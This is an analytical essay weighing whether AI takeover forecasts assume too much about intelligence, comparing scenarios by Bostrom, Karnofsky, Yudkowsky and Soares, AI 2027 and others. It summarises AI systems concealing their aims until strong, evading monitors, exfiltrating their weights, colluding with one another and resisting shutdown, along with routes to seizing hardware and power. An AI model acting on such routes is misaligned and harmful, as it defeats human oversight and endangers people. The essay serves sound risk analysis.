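# Do forecasts of an AI takeover assume too much about the power of intelligence?

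## The dispute and its terms

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Forecasts of a takeover usually begin with superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The standard treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the starkest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. The argument drew new attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per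 cent (Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, 2026).

Many critics object that intelligence is not magic, meaning that the forecasts credit a clever enough machine with powers that cleverness alone does not supply. The forecasters reply that humans are nowhere near the limit of what intelligence can do. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and make copies of themselves.

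The charge has circulated in roughly its present form for ten years. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski compared the imagined machine to a genie and to God. Boing Boing was still recommending the talk in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). At about the time of Cegłowski's talk, the technology writer Kevin Kelly mocked the belief that thinking is a "magic super ingredient" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium. The computer scientist Cal Newport puts the charge most plainly, writing in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that "AI is not magic; it's a technology like any other."

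*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* accepts the slogan that intelligence is not magic but denies that it settles much. It grants that no mind can override physics, then points to Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly placed a photograph of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. If one human can do what looks impossible to others, then looking impossible is weak evidence that something is impossible. This is a fair point, but a video of Rainbolt's striking successes does not show how often he misses, and recognising a sky does not give anyone control over anything.

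### Intelligence, power and motive

A takeover forecast depends on the answers to three questions: how intelligent AI can become, how much power a given level of intelligence confers, and whether an AI would use that power against humans. People often answer all three at once. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records four speakers who argue roughly that AI will surpass human intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit a less intelligent one, and that humans therefore cannot control it. The second step is a large claim about power, but it appears in the chain as though it followed from the meaning of "intelligent".

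Much of the criticism is aimed elsewhere. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, which is a point about how intelligent AI can become. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) deals with motive. It examines the claim that AIs with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and objects that an agent with several goals will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Either criticism could be right and leave open what a superintelligence could do if someone built one and it did want control. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question of its own, apart from how hard alignment is. (A misaligned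 AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want.)

The accusation of magic is mainly aimed at a forecast's capability assumption, which concerns what an AI could do, as distinct from what it would want. That assumption rests on a view about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves for a given increase in its intelligence while its other resources stay the same. How intelligent AI can become also matters, because high returns make no difference to an AI that cannot improve any further. The room for improvement is usually called headroom, the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful child already plays it perfectly. Chess has plenty, but a machine that beats every human at chess gains no power over anyone by doing so. A forecast of takeover therefore requires headroom in tasks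 where better performance brings power.

### How strong is "superintelligent"?

Writers set very different bars for superintelligence. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems. Their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a higher bar for a superintelligence, which "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, also records a stricter usage, in which a superintelligence surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. *The Power of Intelligence* sets the bar highest, at a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, constrained only by the laws of physics.

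The extreme definition is useful because a proof that such a mind could not do something would also apply to every real AI, since any real AI would be weaker. But what an unlimited mind could achieve is no guide to what a machine somewhat better than the best human could achieve. The two sides often talk past each other because the critic attacks the idea of an omnipotent machine, while the forecaster defends the idea of one that merely outperforms every human.

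A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power so large that no rival, or coalition of rivals, could stop its holder. The holder might be an AI or a government that keeps its AI under control, and Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by which of these the experts expect. They also describe two ways people could lose control. A single system might cooperate until it is strong enough to strike, or people might hand over economic and political functions piece by piece until they control little. A sudden takeover by one system requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage when it strikes. A gradual loss of control may never require one, provided people keep handing over functions.

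Even a very impressive ability is not in itself an advantage of this kind. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Sam Winter-Levy about nuclear deterrence distinguishes whether AI would let a state disable a rival's nuclear forces from whether the state could then turn that ability into geopolitical dominance. An AI acting for itself would also have to turn its abilities into dominance.

### Speed, number and quality

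An AI could exceed humans by thinking faster, running in more copies, or having better thoughts. The word "smarter" covers all three, but each requires different evidence.

Suppose a loaf of bread takes three hours to make. The baker works for twenty minutes, and the dough rises and bakes for the rest. A baker who works ten times faster saves eighteen minutes. A hundred bakers with a hundred ovens can make a hundred loaves, but the first still takes three hours. A more skilled baker may know how to make soda bread, which needs no rising and takes about an hour. Or the ordinary loaf may already be about as good as bread can be, leaving even a more skilled baker little to improve.

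Judging the fast baker requires timing how much of the three hours is work and how much is waiting. For the hundred bakers, it matters how well the work divides and how many ovens there are. The better baker is harder to judge, because timing existing bakers won't reveal a recipe that none of them knows.

The same distinctions apply to science. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of gaps in the argument for AI catastrophe, Katja Grace (2022) uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Around a hundred thousand people spent several years building the atomic bomb, and the project still needed their work after John von Neumann, a scientist renowned for his ability, joined it. Grace estimates that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than one person to out-invent such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

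Yet greater numbers do not always make up for lower ability. Grace gives a counterexample in a note. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first AI that can has surpassed the entire species while being only slightly better than its best member. She also allows that many AI systems together might outdo large groups of people. So her argument applies mainly to a single brilliant AI working alone, and much less to a hundred thousand copies of one, if someone has the hardware to run them.

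### The critics' case

Kelly finds five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI, and evidence for none of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than humans at an exponential rate.
2. It will become a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
3. Silicon can hold human intelligence.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. A superintelligence, once it exists, can solve most of our problems.

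Only the last of these is about the power of intelligence. Kelly calls it "thinkism", the fallacy that a shortage of thinking is all that holds progress back. He argues that no one can work out how cells age by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Someone has to run experiments on living tissue, and those can go only as fast as the cells do. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. On the other side of the dispute, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has used the same figure, warning of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither man gives a unit, and Kelly's use of the figure is odd because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity.

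The rest of Kelly's list has held up unevenly. He wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of task AI could complete on its own doubled about every seven months up to early 2025. This is the kind of steady doubling in capability that Kelly said he could not find, although task length is not the same as intelligence. His fourth assumption, that intelligence can grow without limit, is stronger than a takeover requires, since a limit far enough above human intelligence would be sufficient. Kelly acknowledges this but asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Cegłowski, who shares Kelly's scepticism about a takeover, disagrees with him here, because no physical law caps intelligence at the human level and the smartest possible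 mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. Kelly concedes at the end that he could be wrong and that the chance of some AI singularity is above zero.

Cegłowski makes his own objections through humorous examples. He argues that Stephen Hawking could understand everything about his cat and still fail to talk it into a carrier, and that an AI on a server, which also has only talk to work with, might do no better with people. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike cats, follow arguments and accept payment, and that Hawking could have asked someone else to lift the cat. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who attacked emus with machine guns in the 1930s and gave up when the birds scattered. This example shows that a more intelligent side can fail to exterminate a less intelligent one, but humans still controlled Australia.

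His desert island argument is harder to answer. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability to make chips belongs to a civilisation rather than to its cleverest members. Anyone forecasting a takeover therefore has to explain how the AI would get what the rest of civilisation provides. Grace guesses that it could absorb most of the written knowledge from the internet, perhaps better than people do. However, humans can decline to grant it money, legal rights and positions of trust. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* adds that in most scenarios, cutting the electricity supply would stop the "supposedly omnipotent machine".

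*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), an August paper by a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a more academic version of the case. Most of the paper is about motive and argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate. In one section on power, Heylighen calls fears of an all-powerful superintelligence exaggerated. Heylighen writes that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but has diminishing returns for markets, societies and weather, because there is too little reliable information for extra reasoning to produce accurate predictions. Heylighen also argues that an AI cannot learn about the outside world by rewriting itself. It has to gather data, which Heylighen thinks works best as a joint effort of people, instruments and machines.

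His target is what he calls "near-omniscient power". Yudkowsky and Soares claim less than that. Their supplement states that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage", and gives the Spanish conquistadors as a case where a modest lead in technology and planning was enough. Both positions can be true. An AI could be very bad at forecasting the weather and still win, because winning depends on being better than the opponent, who cannot forecast the weather either. The two camps disagree about how large a lead has to be to be decisive, and whether intelligence can produce such a lead without the resources that usually accompany it. The conquistadors are an awkward example for the second question because their advantage did not come from greater native intelligence. As Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves, the Spaniards' brains did not differ significantly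 from those of the people they conquered.

### Arguing from other cases

No one has observed a superintelligence attempting a takeover, so both camps reason from cases they consider similar. A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the outcome occurred. If 3 of 60 comparable bridges collapsed, the base rate of collapse is 5 per cent.

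Cegłowski relies on a reference class without using the term. He imagines visitors in funny robes who make an airtight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. One can weigh their arguments, which he calls the inside view, or notice that they look and sound like a cult, which is the outside view. He thinks AI alarm fares badly on the outside view. The base rate of success among groups that predicted the end of the world is zero, but this is less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of extinction. Other reference classes give different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with human groups that had a technological lead, and such groups often won. Grace compares it with animal species and notes that elephants do not rule gnats. Much of the dispute is over which comparison to use, which base rates cannot settle.

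A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims to which they assign 70 per cent come true, and likewise at other levels of confidence, so a single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. If humanity is still here in ten years, that will fit Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, though it would fit a figure of 1 per cent slightly better. The only way to check such a number in advance is to look at the forecaster's record on other questions, and a good record on elections or chip prices may not make someone reliable about an event with no precedent.

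## What published takeover scenarios require

Only some takeover forecasts depend on an AI that thinks far better than any person. Five widely discussed accounts, published between 2014 and 2025, range from a single machine with abilities nobody has ever had to hundreds of millions of AI systems that do office work competently. Proof that the single machine is impossible would not rule out a takeover by many competent AI systems.

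### Five accounts

Most critics have Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in mind. His AI becomes superintelligent largely by improving itself, and gains what he calls "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, lists these in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) as the abilities to build better AI, hack computers across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, make better plans than humans can imagine, and develop cheap weapons that would overpower human armies. Bostrom's AI conceals its aims until it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom considers rises from human level to superintelligence lasting from minutes to decades, and thinks a slow rise is the least likely.

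This is still the standard route. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it in five steps. People fail to specify what they want. The AI adopts useful intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. It improves itself rapidly, resists correction, and uses its superior intelligence to defeat every attempt to regain control. Only the last step concerns who would win, and it assumes the AI is already superintelligent.

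Karnofsky thinks AI would still be dangerous without any of Bostrom's superpowers. He assumes an AI that can do everything a human working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. He sets aside why AIs might turn on people and asks what would happen if a great many of them did so together.

Karnofsky calculates the number of copies from figures in a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly from comparisons with the brain. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Hardware that had spent a year training the system could run some 300 million copies during the following year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces,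 including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The figures for training compute and for the compute needed to run each copy are both guesses. Karnofsky set the second at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same training compute cuts the count to about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more efficiently, so Karnofsky expects their numbers to grow into the billions.

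A large AI workforce would still have to turn its work into physical force. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would acquire property where nobody could shut them down. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could accumulate money, robots and weapons. He calls this step speculative, and it is the weakest part of his case, because hundreds of millions of copies would have to hide the conspiracy from the people they worked for. He compares the AIs to a population that avoids hopeless local revolts and waits for a chance to rise together.

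Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a fictional AI called Sable, which they offer as one example of how a takeover might go. In the plot, as summarised in Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, a company discovers a technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more processors, and sets it to work on hard mathematics. Sable learns to think in terms its monitors do not understand. It plants its intentions in a weaker version that the company sells to the public, and copies of that version steal Sable's program and run it elsewhere on rented computers. Sable then starts a pandemic. People give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and put AI to work across the economy to replace the lost labour.

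Sable does not try to kill everyone at this stage, because it still needs people to maintain its data centres. It also avoids making itself fully superintelligent, because it is not sure that an improved version would share its goals. So for most of the story it is far less capable than the most powerful mind the book discusses. But Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that by the end of its training Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics.

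Alexander had also worked on *AI 2027*, which he published with Daniel Kokotajlo and three other forecasters in April 2025. The scenario describes an imaginary company that automates its own research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast, so together the copies do about 15 million years of thinking per calendar year. Superintelligence follows within months. In one of the two endings, governments let the AIs build a robot economy, and the AIs kill humanity in 2030 once they no longer need people. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control.

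In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI seeking it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Each replacement can look sensible to whoever makes it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher who is modelling this kind of decline with the mathematician Alvin Moon, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, and that the loss might even feel like a relief.

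| Account | Level of intelligence | Number of copies | New technology | Time allowed | Help from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Far above humans in nearly every field | One system is enough | Self-improving AI and weapons beyond human ability | Most likely minutes to years for the rise to superintelligence | People whom the AI deceives or pays |
| Karnofsky | About that of a skilled professional | Several hundred million, then more | Human-level AI, plus robots and weapons in quantity | No fixed period | Companies run the copies and allies provide property |
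| Yudkowsky and Soares (Sable) | Above the best humans, then superintelligent | One main system and many weaker ones | A new way to scale AI, an artificial disease, and robots or nanotechnology | Years | People supply computing power, money and labour |
| *AI 2027* | Level with the best programmers, then superintelligent | Hundreds of thousands | Automated AI research, a robot economy and biological weapons | About three years, from 2027 to 2030 | Companies and governments hand over the economy |
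| Kulveit and colleagues | Good enough to replace most workers | As many as the economy will pay for | AI and robots that work more cheaply than people | No fixed period | People make every handover themselves |

### If AI never surpassed the best experts

Karnofsky designed his account to work even if no AI ever has better thoughts than the best human expert in the relevant field, although AIs may think faster and run in many copies. The account by Kulveit and colleagues also works under this condition, because an employer has reason to replace an accountant with any machine that does adequate accounts for less than the accountant's salary.

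*AI 2027* would still hold in part. Hundreds of thousands of fast, expert AI programmers would still speed up research, and companies would still have reasons to give them more to do. But the story would lose its later stages, in which AIs outdo every human researcher and outmanoeuvre governments. Without those stages, it would look much like Karnofsky's scenario, probably with a later date.

Sable's takeover depends more on an AI thinking better than human experts. Sable has to succeed as a fugitive with limited hardware, so it cannot simply use a vast workforce in place of brilliance. It also has to deceive its makers and produce a disease that keeps the world's scientists busy for years. A group of human-level experts might manage some of this, but the story gives no reason to expect them to manage all of it. Bostrom's central scenario also fails if the quality of AI thinking is limited,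 although he counts great speed and great numbers as forms of superintelligence too, and such a limit rules out neither.

The surviving accounts have a practical weakness that Bostrom's lacks, because hundreds of millions of AI copies need a great deal of hardware, and people can find data centres and cut off their electricity. Karnofsky argues that even if humans deliberately ran very few AIs, a single one could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few allies and earn enough to rent more servers. He thinks current computer security is poor enough to make this a serious concern. But for a time the AI would still be operating illegally, on a small scale, and would be no cleverer than the people looking for it.

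### Handing over control

Some of the help in these scenarios comes from people the AI has deceived, but much of it is ordinary business. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, as its author's personal view, argues that a superintelligence would also gain control mainly through ordinary business. According to the essay, humans will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically", so the AI won't need to seize it.

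The essay describes two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to study every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the careless firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. Competition therefore rewards firms for giving up oversight, and once they have reorganised around AI, removing it is costly. The author doubts that the world would agree to switch off AI because of a disputed warning, since Americans would not go without electricity for two minutes in 1931. When Thomas Edison died that year, the US government considered cutting off the country's power for that long as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

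This takes one difficult task away from the AI, since a system that already runs the power grid does not have to break into it. But the scenario still makes an assumption about capability. The trading AI must outperform human traders before a firm benefits from trusting it blindly, and the same is true of other functions where firms hand over judgement in return for better results. The essay also assumes, without defending the premise, that some future system will be powerful enough to threaten all of humanity, and then argues that this system will probably be running much of the economy already.

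Under this argument, an AI needs less ability to take over, and the outcome depends more on what people choose to do. Firms can decide whether to check the AI's work, and governments can pay for people who can take it back. The author replies that they could do these things but probably won't, which is a prediction about politics and markets rather than about intelligence.

People can also depend on a system without being controlled by it. Americans could not do without electricity in the 1930s, but they regulated the companies that supplied it. The essay's author observes that customers readily drop one AI for a better one, and that AI is making such changes cheaper. An AI that customers can replace next month has a secure hold only if its replacements share its aims or it can prevent the change, and preventing the change would take abilities that the handover itself does not provide.

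### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) allows a rough test of how much a forecast depends on the question of power. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, divides the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy (65 per cent).
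2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 per cent).
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. AI systems gain enough power to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40 per cent).
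6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent. Without the fifth premise, the product is 12.8 per cent, so if the other five probabilities stay fixed, the overall risk is 12.8 per cent multiplied by the probability of the fifth.

| Probability of the fifth premise | Overall risk |
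|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.13 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 40 per cent (Carlsmith) | 5.1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10.3 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 12.8 per cent |

A reader who is certain that AI would win can raise Carlsmith's estimate by a factor of only 2.5. A reader who thinks AI would need something close to magic to win, and gives it a 1% chance, lowers the estimate to about 1 in 800. Doubting AI's power can therefore remove most of the estimated risk, but being certain of it isn't enough to reach the near-certainty of doom that Yudkowsky and Soares express. That also requires much higher probabilities for the other premises, especially the one about how hard it is to build safe systems.

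In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. To get there by changing only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise its probability from 40 to at least 78 per cent. His note announcing the increase gives only the new total, so it is unclear how much of the change came from a higher opinion of what AI could do.

The calculation is crude, because views about capability also affect other premises. The first premise requires AI to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and the fourth requires it to do a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who doubts the power of intelligence might reasonably halve the probabilities of the first, fourth and fifth premises, which would lower the overall probability to about 0.6 per cent. The fifth premise also depends on more than capability, since a badly organised human response would make it more likely even if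 the AI were no more capable.

### Working back from extinction

Carlsmith reasons forward from the building of a capable AI to a catastrophe. A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, did the reverse in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The team assumed the worst outcome, the death of every human, and asked what an AI would need in order to cause it. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

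Vermeer and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to disprove their own hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate, but did not try to estimate whether it would want to. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, but judged that it would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident.

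The team concluded that the AI would have to do four things to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support once society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that could do all four, perhaps unintentionally. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

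None of the four is a level of intelligence. In principle, people could give a fairly ordinary AI control of physical systems that a brilliant one lacks. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found AI unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but capable of considerable devastation if people chose to program it to cause harm, let it into critical systems and give it the power to make decisions.

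However, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, objects in *Yes, RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that extinction is harder to achieve than takeover. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later what to do with everyone.

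The objection is right that the two outcomes differ, but the percentage is misleading. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could go on to bomb other cities. The number of people it killed in Rotterdam is a poor measure of the force it needed to make that threat. An AI would need to be able to make a comparable threat, and gaining that ability is most of the difficulty.

The Observatory also complains that the team looked at only three methods, when a superintelligence might choose one that nobody has thought of. The study can therefore show that certain known methods would be hard to use, but not that no other method exists. This objection affects the study's four requirements less, because an AI using an unknown method to kill everyone would still have to act on the physical world and outlast the people who kept it running.

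### Power, chips and repairs

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently provide all of them. An AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop working, so Sable waits until it has enough automated factories and robots, or else nanotechnology.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers two answers to the problem in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In the slower one, AI manoeuvres itself into power first, and the world spends a few decades building more chips and robots before the AI dispenses with humans. The engineering is hard to fault, since machines that could do all the necessary work would not need people. But the scenario requires humans to remain either content or powerless throughout those decades.

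Byrnes himself thinks AIs could take a much faster route, wiping out humanity after very little preparation and then rebuilding enough industry to sustain themselves, provided there were already enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If nobody made new chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, half would remain after six and a half years, which is a fair amount of time to restart a factory. Electricity would run short much sooner, because many power stations would stop within days or weeks without staff and fuel deliveries. The AIs would also have to restart the suppliers, spread across many countries, that provide a chip factory's machines, chemicals and replacement parts.

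Hundreds of millions of AIs could direct a great deal of work, but they would have to do physical work, such as repairing turbines, with whatever robots were available. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can, and to need only about as much computing power as one gaming computer has. If he is wrong about either, the fast route becomes far less plausible. The number of capable robots may matter more here than the intelligence of the AIs controlling them.

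An AI's dependence on human labour protects human lives more than human control. Karnofsky counts the enslavement or forcible containment of humanity as a defeat. An AI that needed workers could pay or threaten them, as human rulers have. The workers would have some bargaining power, since they could refuse to maintain the machines. But they would have to act together, and their refusal would fail if the AI found enough people willing to do the work.

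### What reviewers made of the 2025 book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed about whether its claims about capability were a weak point. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats them as the strongest part of the book. The reviewer, a parent, compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to steal biscuits. Children can exploit a parent's inattention, but they don't know enough to see which clues will give them away. Her doubts are about how superintelligence would arise. She expects the leading companies to produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others, and she is least convinced by the book's claim that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

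Her comparison of parents and children captures how hard it is to deceive someone who understands the situation better. It is less useful as evidence about intelligence alone, because parents also own the house, control the money and can pick the children up. At the start of a takeover, a superintelligence would have better judgement than humans, but humans would still control the resources.

Kraus is more doubtful that intelligence would be enough. He reads Sable's story as a list of points where people could have stopped it. Researchers could have become alarmed when it began to think in a language they did not understand, the company could have guarded its program better, and biological laboratories could have tightened their security. Cheaper AIs could have read its messages and memory for signs of a plot. He also finds it implausible that, in a world with AI that powerful, a plague could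 last for years without anyone suspecting an AI of causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as only one possible path, so blocking a few of its steps would make a takeover harder without refuting them. How much harder depends on how many other paths there are, which nobody knows.

Another of Kraus's objections concerns the pace of research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, extract everything it could from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. It would also design its technology with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research enormously, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something as difficult as a microscopic self-replicating factory, particularly for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

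He also argues that by the time a superintelligence exists, it may have to compete with billions of capable AI agents as well as billions of people. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Karnofsky says much the same about hopes for a balance of power between AIs. This reply works only if nearly all the AIs would rather cooperate with each other than with humans, which is a claim about their motives. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might still be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Even a few loyal AIs could help if they reported the plot and people believed them.

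The most persistent complaint was that the AI becomes dangerous too suddenly. Alexander objects that the technique transforming Sable appears from nowhere and does exactly what the plot requires. It turns a world of many competing AIs, improving over several years, into one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous almost at once. In his view, the authors should have either defended such a jump or written a story that did not need it.

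In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier makes a similar criticism of the book's argument as a whole. The book claims that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. She says this makes sense if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, because researchers could then learn little about later systems from earlier ones. But the book barely mentions such a leap and does not defend it. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, whereas actual systems have spent years there. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a fast rise. Collier disagrees because, without one, it is hard to see why disaster should be certain or why every attempt to prevent it must fail.

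Byrnes defends a sudden jump, though he expects today's language models to stall. He thinks a different kind of AI, one that works more like the brain, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent after at most about thirty person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, by his comparison, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He cites the human brain as evidence that a compact, very general learning method exists. The brain is good evidence for this, but it took a very long time to evolve, and its existence does not show how quickly engineers could improve on a copy.

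Collier is more convincing than Yudkowsky on how certain a takeover is. If AI's intelligence rose more slowly, people would have more chances to notice trouble and learn from it. A takeover would still be possible, since neither Karnofsky's scenario nor that of Kulveit and colleagues requires a sudden leap in intelligence.

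## What physical law allows

The case that AI could far surpass people usually starts from physics. The brain is a physical object, so at least one arrangement of matter can do what people do. Evolution produced that arrangement under constraints that engineers don't face. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists several. The brain has to fit in a small space, run on little energy, grow and maintain itself from a limited set of genes, and work with slow and unreliable parts, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw its power from the grid. If it could do the same kind of thinking as a brain, it could do more of it and faster, so human ability is not a physical upper limit.

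The possible gain in speed over the brain is large. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for each firing of a neuron. The computer would still do in one second what takes the neuron 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Their estimate covers only passing on a signal. It leaves out the process that determines whether the neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand steps.

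A program also has advantages that even a much faster brain would lack. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can copy a program along with everything it has learned, move it to a better computer, or pause and restart it. Copies can also share what they learn directly, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

The weak point in the argument is the condition that a computer could do the same kind of thinking. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. When he wrote, a chip capable of a tenth of that cost about $10,000, so enough chips would have cost about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could do 400 times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's estimate. But nobody had the software to make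 either the chips or Fugaku do everything a person can do.

Physical law also permits a railway tunnel from London to New York. Showing that something is physically possible doesn't establish whether anyone can work out how to do it, what it would cost or how long it would take.

### What 20 watts could buy

Computers are very far from the physical limit on how much they can do with a given amount of energy. The limit comes from erasing information. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to a known value, such as 0, whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

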